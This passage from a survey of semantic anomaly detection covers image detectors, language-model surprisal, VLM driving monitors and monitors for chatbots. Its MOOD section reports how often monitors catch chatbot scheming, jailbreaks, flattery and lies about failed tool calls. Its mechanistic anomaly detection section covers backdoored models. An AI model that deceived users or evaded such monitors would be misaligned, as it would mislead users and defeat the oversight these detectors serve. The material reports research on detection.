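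In the main test, the detector, trained on 125,253 celebrity photographs, had to find one of their 100 "weird" faces among 15 ordinary ones from the same collection. It ranked the weird face first about 40% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. As a control, Bhattad and colleagues replaced the weird face with an ordinary celebrity photograph from outside the collection. The detector ranked that photograph first about 20% of the time, so part of its success came from differences between photo collections, perhaps in resolution. The gap between 40% and 20% is better evidence that it detects odd faces, though masks and makeup may account for some of it.

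The detector would also miss many third eyes, because it ignores a 32-pixel margin on every side. This leaves only the middle quarter of the image, which could exclude an eye high on the forehead.

### A global network checked by a local one

GCAD, the method published with MVTec LOCO, compares the outputs of two networks instead of hiding parts of the image. A pretrained network first computes features for small squares of the image. A global encoder then reproduces these features after compressing the whole image into a bottleneck of 32 numbers. Its output is inaccurate even for normal images, so comparing it directly with the original features would raise many false alarms. Another network, without a bottleneck, therefore learns to predict the global encoder's output on normal images, including its usual errors.

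On a normal image, the two outputs match even where both are blurred. If the image contains an extra cable, the network without a bottleneck can rely on local detail and predicts the usual output for a cable. The global encoder can't fit the extra cable into its code, so its output differs. A separate local branch looks for scratches and stains.

EfficientAD uses the same principle with a faster design. Its autoencoder compresses each image to 64 numbers. Its student network, which works on squares of 33 × 33 pixels, learns to predict both the teacher's output and the autoencoder's. For an eye on a cheek, the student should predict a slightly blurred eye. If the autoencoder can encode only two eyes in their usual places, its output at the cheek will be skin or some distorted mixture, and the difference between the two outputs will show where the extra eye is.

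Batzner measured these AUROCs on MVTec LOCO:

| Detector | Information it uses | Logical | Structural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student–Teacher | Small squares | 66.5% | 88.3% |
| PatchCore | Patch features | 75.8% | 84.8% |
| GCAD | Small squares and the whole image | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| EfficientAD | Small squares and the whole image | 86.8% | 94.7% |

A global bottleneck clearly helps with logical anomalies, but GCAD does worse than Student–Teacher on structural ones. This fits a warning in *LogiCo* that a global branch lacks fine detail and may make subtle defects harder to detect. EfficientAD avoids this loss, but Batzner notes that it still has difficulty detecting fine-grained logical anomalies, such as a screw that is two millimetres too long.

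Both methods trail the best component models on logical anomalies, especially where parts can lie anywhere. For example, GCAD missed an extra washer in a screw bag. A code flexible enough to describe six loose parts in any arrangement can probably describe seven as well. GCAD's creators also found that enlarging the bottleneck slightly worsened the detection of logical anomalies, because the encoder could then copy parts of its input, which is a milder form of the problem autoencoders have.

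*Normality Prior Guided Multi-Semantic Fusion Network for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) addresses this leak by giving the decoder information about normal images. Its network replaces detailed features with the closest entries from small codebooks learned on normal data, and adds a fixed description derived from the product's name. It averages 85.9% AUROC on MVTec LOCO, compared with 83.3% for GCAD, but EfficientAD had already reached 90.7%. Like a patch memory, the codebooks alone can't block an extra part, because an eye on a cheek would match the entry for a normal eye.

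### Objects that don't fit the scene

For objects in everyday scenes, a detector can predict names instead of pixels. Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, come close to the score at the start of this section. One classifier names each object from its own pixels. A second network also uses the names, sizes and positions of the other objects. For an ordinary chair in a living room, the two predictions should agree. For an elephant in the same room, they should differ, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is the anomaly score. In one direction, this is

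$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{object}} \,\|\, p_{\text{context}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{object}}(y) \log \frac{p_{\text{object}}(y)}{p_{\text{context}}(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible names. If the first classifier is certain that it sees an elephant, the sum reduces to $-\log p_{\text{context}}(\text{elephant})$, the surprisal in context. It doesn't subtract the overall surprisal, so an object that is rare everywhere would also score high.

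Acharya and colleagues tested this on 106,036 photographs into which they had pasted objects that didn't fit. The AUROC was 98.0%, but only 58.9% without the part of the network that models context. The first classifier's confidence gave 4.3%, so it ranked almost all the pasted objects as *more* normal than the rest. Visible seams are unlikely to explain the full method's success, because the context model works with names, sizes and positions. But the pasted objects broke rules about size and about which objects occur together, and the network was designed to use both kinds of information.

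Real photographs are harder. In *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026) collected 1,026 of them, including people running on a track (normal) and on a highway (anomalous). Their detector, CC-CLIP, builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It computes separate features for the subject, its surroundings and the whole scene, then combines them. After training on about 23,000 synthetic images, it reached an AUROC of 80.2% on the real ones. It reached 63.2% with only the subject features, 58.9% with only the surroundings and 60.5% with only the whole scene. This suggests that the anomalies are mostly in how subject and surroundings combine, as they should be in a good test of context.

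Mishra and colleagues also offer a proof that a single representation of the whole image isn't enough. If a network gives the runner on the track and the runner on the highway identical features, no detector that uses those features can classify both correctly. This is true, but it doesn't rule out a single representation that preserves the difference, so the case for separate branches rests on the experiments.

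CC-CLIP's training includes anomalous examples, which gives it an advantage over most detectors. On an older collection of out-of-context scenes, it classified 95.2% of the test images correctly, but the test set was small (40 of 42 images). CC-CLIP also assumes one dominant subject, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how to handle anomalies in the relations between several subjects, such as a hydrant on top of a mailbox.

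More training examples might help. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, used an image generator to replace one object in each of 97,722 photographs with an object from a randomly chosen category. They asked three large vision-language models whether the new object's location and size were plausible, and whether it was likely to appear with the objects around it. The models agreed on 73,929 images, and in a sample of 1,000, people agreed with their verdict 95.1% of the time.

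Yang and colleagues then trained three small models, one for each criterion. On new images with replaced objects, the models judged size correctly in 65.9% of cases, location in 75.4% and company in 79.9%. On unaltered photographs, where every object should pass, they were correct in 83.2%, 91.4% and 87.0% of cases. An object is out of context if it fails any one criterion, so the three models together would wrongly flag between 17% and 38% of ordinary objects.

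They take the results on unaltered photographs as evidence that the models don't rely on traces left by the image generator, but a model that treated such traces as a sign of a bad fit would also do well on photographs without any. The results on replaced objects are more informative and considerably lower.

There is little comparable evidence for faces. *Seeing What Is Not There* (2017) reports a preliminary search for faces without a visible body. The search combined a face detector with a network that scores how well the surrounding context suits a face. Of the 500 regions with the most face-like content and the least suitable context, 27 showed such a face, compared with 14 when the context score was random.

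### When the prediction misleads

Often, more than one thing could fill a gap. In *COSMO* (2018), researchers removed a bag from a scene with a monitor and a laptop, and a model that restores missing objects added a keyboard. The keyboard is plausible, but a detector that relied on this prediction would count the original bag as an error.

Predicting a single value for each pixel makes this problem worse. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the 60% of faces with a closed mouth and 40 in the 40% with an open mouth, and the rest of the face gives no clue. A network that minimises the absolute error predicts 200, so every open mouth produces an error of 160. A third eye on the cheek, with an iris of brightness 60 where the skin should be 200, produces an error of only 140. By this measure, an open mouth is more anomalous than a third eye. A model that predicts probabilities would give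 the open mouth a probability of 40%, which is a surprisal of just 1.3 bits.

The size and position of the hidden box matter too. If the box covers only the lower half of a third eye, the visible upper half makes the rest easy to predict. If the boxes measure 32 × 32 pixels and don't overlap, a 24 × 12 pixel eye in a random position lies entirely within one box only about 18% of the time. Moving the box in steps of 8 pixels guarantees that some box covers the whole eye, but a 128 × 128 pixel image then takes 169 predictions instead of 16. Larger boxes also help, but they hide more context, which makes the prediction less certain.

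Even when the box covers the whole anomaly, the anomaly affects the predictions for everything else. If three eyes sit in a row, hiding one of the outer ones leaves two that might pass for a normal pair. The network may then predict skin where a real eye belongs, causing the detector to mark the wrong eye. The score itself has this ambiguity because mutual information is symmetric. If a bottle of orange juice has a cherry label, the label and the juice are equally unexpected given each other. This matters less if the detector only has to flag the image.

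Networks that mix information across the image also change the features of normal patches near an anomaly. *What Remains Normal?* (2026) proposes recording these changes in advance by inserting artificial alterations into normal images and collecting the features of nearby patches whose pixels stayed the same. The detector includes a selection of these features in its memory of normal patches, which stays the same size. EfficientAD avoids the problem in its student and teacher networks by computing each feature from a square of only 33 × 33 pixels, though its autoencoder still depends on the whole image.

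Finally, a powerful image generator may fill the gap with something as odd as the original. The generator Yang and colleagues used could paint objects that didn't fit, but only because a text prompt specified them. They found that stronger generators tend to produce objects that suit the scene, which is what a detector needs. The risk is greater if the generator was trained on pictures that include edited faces and fantasy art. If it gave an eye in a forehead patch a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000, the third eye's score would fall from 14 bits to about 4.

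## Text that makes no sense: token probabilities and internal representations

A language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, much as some image detectors predict a hidden region from its surroundings. An absurd word should therefore have a high surprisal. In "She seasoned the soup with Tuesday", every word is common, but a good model would give the last one a low probability. It is difficult to turn this signal into a score that separates nonsense from ordinary text.

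### One absurd word in a hundred

A common score for a whole text is its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})}$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens.

Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, each with a surprisal of 3 bits, so its perplexity is 8.0. Replacing one token with an absurd word whose surprisal is 15 bits, which makes it about 4,000 times less probable than the original token, raises the average to 3.12 bits and the perplexity to about 8.7. Ordinary passages differ by more than that, because a legal notice is easier to predict than a poem. If their average surprisals have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the AUROC for detecting the absurd word is about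 57%. Ordinary variation hid the third eye in the pixel likelihood in the same way, but more severely.

A detector that used the highest surprisal in a passage instead of the average would give high scores to many ordinary passages, because names, numbers and changes of subject are hard to predict. If one ordinary token in 200 has a surprisal of 15 bits or more, 39% of ordinary 100-token passages contain at least one such token.

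High surprisal can also just mean that a word is rare. Suppose a model gives "Tuesday" and "asafoetida" (a spice) the same surprisal of 15 bits after "She seasoned the soup with". Across all text, "Tuesday" has a surprisal of 13 bits and "asafoetida" 23. Subtracting the overall surprisal from the surprisal in context, as in the score for misplaced parts of an image, gives 2 bits for "Tuesday" and −8 for "asafoetida". The corrected score is therefore higher for "Tuesday", which makes no sense in the sentence, than for "asafoetida", which is only rare.

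But it doesn't help with unusual phrasing. If there are eight equally good ways to say something, each gets at most an eighth of the probability and so has a surprisal of at least 3 bits, even if the model puts all its probability on phrasings with that meaning. Oddly phrased text can therefore have higher perplexity than fluent nonsense.

### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, tested whether surprisal distinguishes nonsense from unlikely events. They wrote 70 phrase beginnings and gave each four endings. For example, "Chilling a drink using" could continue with "ice" (probable), "snow" (improbable), "fire" (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). An impossible event breaks a law of nature, but people can still imagine it. Their inconceivable events put an abstract thing where only a physical one makes sense, so there is nothing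 to imagine. On this scale, a three-eyed face is impossible at worst, because people can picture one.

In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for the inconceivable ones. In the second, 50 people rated each event's likelihood from 0 to 100.

| Kind of event | People who chose the intended category | Average rating of likelihood |
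| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People gave impossible and inconceivable events practically the same ratings but mostly sorted them into different categories, so they must have used something other than a simple likelihood threshold. Hu and colleagues suggest that the mind may treat nonsense like a type error in a computer program. A program that computes square roots can work with 45 but rejects the word "dog" before it calculates anything. The researchers leave open whether the difference is one of degree, because people might still agree on a ranking if asked to compare inconceivable events directly.

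The third experiment measured each ending's average surprisal per token in five language models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. In every model, this average rose from probable to improbable, impossible and inconceivable endings. Word frequency can't explain the rise, because the inconceivable endings were more common in ordinary text than the other three kinds. Simple counts of which words follow which can't explain it either, because a model based on such counts from 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate the four categories. The neural models had evidently learned something about events that these counts don't capture.

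But these conditions were much easier than those a detector faces. Each set of endings shared the same beginning, and the researchers knew where the odd word would be. A detector usually has only one version of a text and doesn't know which word to check.

Surprisal also reflects what people write about, which includes fiction and figures of speech. Hu and colleagues give the example of a wizard who plucks a scale from his "fire-breathing" companion, where "dragon" is a very likely next word although dragons don't exist. A phrase like "washing your hair with applause" might also be a metaphor. Hu and colleagues told their participants to take the phrases literally, but there is no obvious way to restrict a model's probabilities to literal readings.

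Evidence from other kinds of sentence is less favourable. Hu and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models did poorly on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Both sentences contain the same words, so only their order makes one less likely than the other. Hu and colleagues suspect that social roles like these depend more on context than the physical facts in the phrases they studied.

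### Surprise inside the network

A language model also computes a vector for every token at each layer, and these representations may contain information that the output probabilities don't show. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted a 768-dimensional Gaussian to the representations of tokens from 1,000 ordinary sentences, separately for each layer of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. A token's surprise at a layer is its negative log-density under that layer's Gaussian, which rises with the square of the token's Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

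They then compared normal sentences with anomalous versions of them. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, which has 12 layers and was the best of the three models.

| Kind of anomaly | Example | Layers where surprise rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | The cats won't *eating* the food | From layers 3–4 |
| Meaning | The plane *laughed* on the runway | From about layer 9 |
| Common sense | The hamster *lifted* a backpack | None |

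The order is plausible, since earlier work had also found grammatical information in lower layers and information about meaning in higher ones. But one set of meaning errors, with sentences such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", already registered in the early layers. In BERT and XLNet, only errors of grammar registered. In all three models, surprise in the lowest layers mostly tracked how rare a word was, so using a network's internal layers doesn't automatically remove that problem.

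The missing response to commonsense anomalies is the most relevant result here, because RoBERTa's output did distinguish some of them. One set of sentences replaced a typical person with an atypical one, such as "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs" instead of "Prosecutors accuse defendants". RoBERTa's output gave the typical word a higher probability in 94% of pairs, while the internal surprise score picked the anomalous sentence in only 49%. In another set, a customer and a waitress traded places, so that the customer had served the waitress. The internal score was again no better than chance. (The test of output probabilities couldn't handle these pairs, which differ in more than one word.)

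Four years later, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found that representations do separate such categories if one looks in the right direction. They took the phrases from *Shades of Zero* and recorded the representation of the full stop at the end of each one. For two categories, such as probable and impossible, they averaged the differences between matching phrases:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

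where $r_i^{+}$ is the representation of the probable version of phrase $i$, and $r_i^{-}$ that of the impossible version. To compare two new sentences, they computed the product $r \cdot \bar{v}$ for each. The sentence with the larger value counts as the more probable one.

The directions also worked on new kinds of anomaly. The original impossible phrases broke physical laws, but the test sentences included biological impossibilities, such as someone about to be born with two wings. The original inconceivable phrases misused abstract nouns, while the test included sentences such as "The laptop bought the teacher", which only reorders ordinary words. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions distinguished every pair of categories in the tests at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. The directions did worse in smaller models, where output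 probabilities were better at distinguishing probable from inconceivable sentences.

Lepori and colleagues also predicted what share of people would call a single event possible. These are some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google:

| Someone is about to ... | Prediction from directions | Prediction from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
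| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes five hours from five years. These examples are hand-picked, but across three collections of human judgements, the directions also predicted people's answers better than sentence probability did.

This result seems to conflict with the earlier one, in which internal surprise missed commonsense anomalies altogether. The newer models are larger, which probably explains part of the difference. Another reason may be that a distance adds up deviations in all directions, most of which have nothing to do with whether a sentence makes sense. Suppose the 768 numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an absurd sentence shifts the representation by 4 along one direction. The squared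 distance of normal sentences averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. The shift adds only 16, which gives an AUROC of about 61%. A detector that measured only the relevant direction would reach 99.8%.

If this is right, a language model can represent that a sentence is absurd even when neither the sentence's output probability nor its distance from normal sentences shows this clearly. But finding the direction took labelled examples of absurd sentences, which a detector trained only on normal text doesn't have. The direction also worked on new kinds of anomaly, which suggests that developers may not need examples of every kind, though they would still need some. Someone would also have to check that the direction works on single sentences in long texts, not just on short phrases.

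### Monitoring conversations

Developers have begun to test these scores as monitors for chatbots. The usual monitor is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled conversations to recognise unsafe ones. It can miss kinds of misbehaviour that its training didn't cover, which a detector of unfamiliar conversations might catch.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark that measures how much such a detector helps. Existing guard models have learned from so many examples that it is hard to find a failure new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested whether the monitors caught those failures.

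They added two detectors to the guard model. The first is the average perplexity under a language model trained on safe conversations. The second is the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's features in the guard model and those of safe conversations. They combined the scores as

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

and chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce the share of familiar failures caught. They set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind. The table gives the share of each kind of failure caught (the recall), using Gemma 2 9B.

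| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With feature distance | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
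| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Adding a detector to a guard model gave a worthwhile but very uneven gain in recall. Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes a test set of familiar failures, which the guard model already caught about 91% of the time. Across the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. In a second family of models, a small guard model with a detector did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger without one.

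The lies about tools are the closest case here to semantic incoherence. In some of these conversations, the chatbot tries to add an item to a to-do list, receives an error message and tells the user that it has added the item. The confirmation would be ordinary after a successful call and is wrong only because of the error before it. With both detectors, the monitor caught 0.7% of these cases, which is less than the share of harmless conversations it flagged by mistake. The training data contained only successful calls, so the error message was unfamiliar, but even that didn't make the conversations stand out.

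Averaging seems to explain part of this failure. Feng and colleagues examined the perplexity of individual tokens and found many unexpected tokens in flattering replies. The conversations involving deception about tools contained only a few, which did not show up in the average.

The feature distance has a different weakness. In a guard model trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations, the features of familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. The feature distance improved detection most for failures far from this line and little for flattery, which lay along it. Feng and colleagues explain that a network can merge inputs whose differences didn't matter in its training. A conversation can therefore be new to the network without having unusual features.

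Unfamiliar conversations can also be harmless. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, and the monitor with feature distance flagged 98.4% of them. After they added just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's normal data, it flagged only 7.6% and caught as many failures as before. This fix needs little data, but a developer has to notice each kind of false alarm first.

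Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, go further and use no harmful examples at all. Their detector, T3, converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole text. It does this with three different embedding models and compares the result with embeddings of safe prompts. One of its four measures is

$$\text{Density}(y) = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\,y \in B_k(x_i)\,\right]$$

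where $y$ is the new prompt, $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the safe ones, and $B_k(x_i)$ is the smallest ball around $x_i$ that contains its $k$ nearest safe neighbours. A prompt that falls into few of these balls lies in a sparsely populated region. With three embedding models, T3 has 12 such numbers per prompt. It learns their usual distribution from safe prompts and flags unusual combinations.

On six collections of toxic text, the better version of T3 reached AUROCs between 96% and 99%. For OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts flagged 2.0% of safe ones, compared with 75.2% for the best guard model tested. The safe examples were mostly instructions and questions for a chatbot, while several of the toxic collections consist of social media posts, so a detector could do well just by recognising social media posts. Harmless posts from the same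 sources would be a useful control.

T3 did much worse where harmful and harmless prompts probably look more alike. On XSTest, which includes short harmful questions phrased much like innocent ones, the two versions of T3 reached 58% and 68%, while DuoGuard, a guard model trained on harmful examples, reached 84%. On a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, T3 wrongly flagged 22% to 25% of them at the threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts.

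Neither MOOD nor T3 was designed to find absurd statements, and harm is different from incoherence. An embedding of a whole text mostly reflects its subject and tone, so the embedding of a recipe that calls for two cups of Tuesday would probably still be close to those of other recipes.

### Whether an output arose for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual causes of a network's output, whereas the monitors so far score how unusual a text or its representation looks. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, introduces the idea with a network that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of finding out what a model knows.) Normally, the network predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief replaces the diamond with a good fake,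 the network predicts the same picture for a different reason.

More generally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the network's output, such as how safe the diamond appears, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average on trusted examples. For a new input $x^*$, we ask how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the causes that also make $f$ vary among the trusted examples. If much of it comes from other causes, the input is a mechanistic anomaly. This test requires a precise definition of what it means to explain a network's behaviour, which ARC did not yet have when it proposed the idea.

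Experiments have therefore used simpler substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice" and similar characters) and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from the other ("Bob"). They then trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names and tested whether the detectors could identify Bob-like cases among harder questions. Most detectors measured how far the model's internal activity was from its activity on the trusted Alice-like examples.

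The table gives AUROCs averaged over the detectors for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 86% | 93% |
| Squaring | 96% | 97% |
| Populations of cities | 91% | 49% |
| Sentiment of a text | 49% | 53% |

The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked across all tasks and both models. Some failures on other tasks can be explained by Llama never having properly learned the faulty rule. But detection was also poor on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn the rules. Trying other scores often didn't help. Several detectors based on internal activity had nearly the same pattern of successes and failures, with correlations of 0.97 and above.

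Johnston and colleagues also tested questions where both rules give the same answer, so the output doesn't show which rule the model used. The detectors generally did about as well on these as on questions where the answers differ. This is what mechanistic anomaly detection should achieve, but it doesn't prove that the detectors detected the faulty reasoning, because they may have responded to the names. In an earlier version with only one name per character, detection was better on most tasks, which suggests that the detectors had been relying on the name. Using more names reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

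*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests how the network responds to small changes in its parameters instead of measuring distances between representations. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanism, changing that mechanism should affect both similarly. The method therefore makes many small random changes to the parameters and records how the network's error (its loss) on each input responds. It flags an input whose loss doesn't rise and fall with that of any trusted input.

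Suppose four random changes alter the error on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane by 2, −1, 1 and −2 units. On a new photograph, the same changes alter the error by 3, −1, 1 and −3. The correlation is 0.99, so the network seems to process both photographs in the same way. A third photograph has a small mark that an attacker has trained the network to label "aeroplane". The same changes alter its error by 1, 2, −2 and −1. The correlation with the first photograph is zero, so the network seems to produce the same label by a different mechanism.

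Hidden triggers like this mark are called backdoors, and the method detects them well. On a standard image benchmark covering seven attacks and four datasets, it scored 0.93 for defence effectiveness, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. For language models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports AUROCs of at least 98% across several types of backdoor, including cases where an attacker disguised the internal representations. The evidence for other anomalies, such as out-of-distribution images, is still preliminary. Backdoors are also a favourable test, because the attacker adds a second mechanism to the network.

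A network may recognize a three-eyed face by the same mechanism it uses for ordinary faces. Suppose it labels an image "face" when it detects eyes, a nose and a mouth. It detects all of these in the three-eyed face, and the extra eye activates the same eye features as the other two. Small changes to those features would affect the error on this photograph in much the same way as on photographs of ordinary faces, so the method would correctly indicate that the network called it a face for the usual reason. More generally, ARC notes that a model "might behave normally even on outliers".

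The result depends on which output we examine. If the same network also estimated a person's age from the distance between the eyes, a third eye might disturb that calculation and produce a mechanistic anomaly. If none of the network's outputs depends on the number or position of the eyes, its processing may contain nothing unusual to detect.

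## Language and vision-language models as judges of what is normal

A detector that learns only from its own normal images can't flag a hydrant on top of a mailbox unless those images show how hydrants and mailboxes are usually arranged. A language model's training text includes street scenes, repair manuals and traffic laws, so it may rate the hydrant's position as absurd even if no training example mentioned the two objects together. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models as the model of normality, along with vision-language models (VLMs), which also accept images. The normal data then only have to supply what general knowledge doesn't cover, such as the contents of a particular bag of screws.

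### What a description leaves out

In the simplest design, a vision system turns the image into a written description, a prompt combines the description with task instructions, and a language model returns a verdict, usually with a reason.

The language model judges the image only from its description. If a three-eyed face and a normal face are both described as "a smiling woman with brown hair", the model cannot tell them apart, however much it knows about faces. Suppose descriptions of three-eyed faces mention the third eye 20% of the time, and the language model flags all of those and wrongly flags 5% of all other descriptions. It then catches 24% of three-eyed faces, and its yes-or-no verdicts have an AUROC of 59.5%. The third eye affected the pixel likelihood too little to matter, whereas here it decides the verdict when the description mentions it, but the description usually omits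 it.

Descriptions are especially likely to fail on images that defy expectation. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model ignores visible evidence, such as a sixth finger, and reports the commonsense alternative. A VLM that judges the image directly does not rely on a written description, but it can still make this mistake.

### Traffic lights on a truck

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) reported an early test of this design in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. Two failures of Tesla cars motivated the work. In one, the automatic driving system disengaged because a truck was carrying out-of-use traffic lights. In the other, cars braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The cars had arguably identified the objects correctly, but should have ignored them because of their surroundings.

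Elhafsi and colleagues recreated these situations in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector compared the camera image with a list of objects and phrases such as "near the road". The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, received the resulting description and a worked example. For each object, it had to answer whether the object was common, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. In the worked example, a pedestrian with a bright green balloon is an anomaly because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light.

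They compared this monitor with two conventional detectors. One, SCOD, estimates how uncertain an object detector is about its predictions. The other uses a version of the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's features lie from those of ordinary driving scenes. The table gives the share of anomalies each monitor caught and the share of frames it wrongly flagged on drives without anomalies. The "strange objects" include an elephant and a boat in the next lane.

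| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards | Traffic lights on trucks | Strange objects | False alarms on ordinary drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 32% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 5% |
| Feature distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 5% |
| Language model with perfect descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The first row overstates the language model's advantage, because the model raised false alarms about six times as often as the other two. The scoring was also generous, since an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged even one frame in which the anomaly was visible. On the drives with anomalies, the language model wrongly flagged 12% of the ordinary frames. A monitor that flagged 12% of frames at random would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds.

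The last row is more convincing. With correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model caught every anomaly and raised far fewer false alarms, so most of its errors came from the object detector. One common error was describing things as "on a billboard" when the scene had none.

The driving system's object detector was separate from the one that wrote the descriptions, and the language model couldn't tell when the driving system's detector made a mistake. On ordinary drives, the language model raised a warning 9% of the time when that detector was wrong, compared with 42% when it was right. SCOD, which is designed to measure an object detector's uncertainty, caught 80% of the mistakes, with 46% false alarms. It makes sense that the language model did worse, because it had only a description from a different detector. Elhafsi and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of monitor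 complement each other.

In a second experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls with an extra object on the table. In 250 trials, the extra object looked like a block or bowl. For example, a spatula with a square purple head was placed on a table with purple blocks. The language model flagged 86% of these lookalikes and 16% of other extra objects, which is close to how people would judge them. However, among the trials with lookalikes, the model flagged 83% of those where the robot failed and 90% of those where the robot succeeded, so its warnings didn't predict failure. The robot failed about 30% of the time even without an extra object, often for no apparent reason, and a language model's general knowledge doesn't include the quirks of a particular robot.

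Later driving monitors give the images directly to a VLM, and one difficulty is speed. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) reduced the time per check to about half a second, partly by storing the model's parameters with fewer bits. But with one of these compression formats, recall fell to 10.6%.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) also changed the question, from whether a scene is strange to whether the car responds to it correctly. A picture of a stop sign, for example, is a problem only if the car brakes for it. The monitor predicts from a short stretch of video whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, and then compares this prediction with what the car did next.

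On 235 generated clips, the monitor was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the same VLM judging the video in one step. It caught 77% of the anomalies instead of 54%, but false alarms rose from 7% to 12%. A variant in which people marked the moment of decision in each clip caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road. Missing a failure to react is probably more dangerous than missing a needless reaction. The variant also took a median of 47 seconds per clip, during which a car at 72 km/h travels more than 900 metres. This is too slow to prevent an accident, though the variant could review recorded drives.

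### Generated images and real photographs

A driving monitor can be limited to a few questions about the road. Finding whatever is odd in an arbitrary image is harder, and two datasets from 2025 test whether VLMs can do it.

*Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* introduces AnomReason, a collection of 21,539 realistic pictures from three image generators. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drafted the annotations in a procedure called AnomAgent. It first lists the objects in a picture, using several prompts so that it misses fewer. It then checks each object by itself and in relation to the others. Finally, it merges duplicates and gives each anomaly a name, a description, a reason and a score for how realistic it looks. One anomaly is a pair of large pipes resting on a person's shoulder, with no hand holding them and no dent in the jacket. Human annotators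 reviewed all 174,872 suggestions, about 8 per picture, and kept an average of 5.9.

The main task is to produce such a list for a new picture. Automatic matching compares the model's answers with the annotations and gives an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

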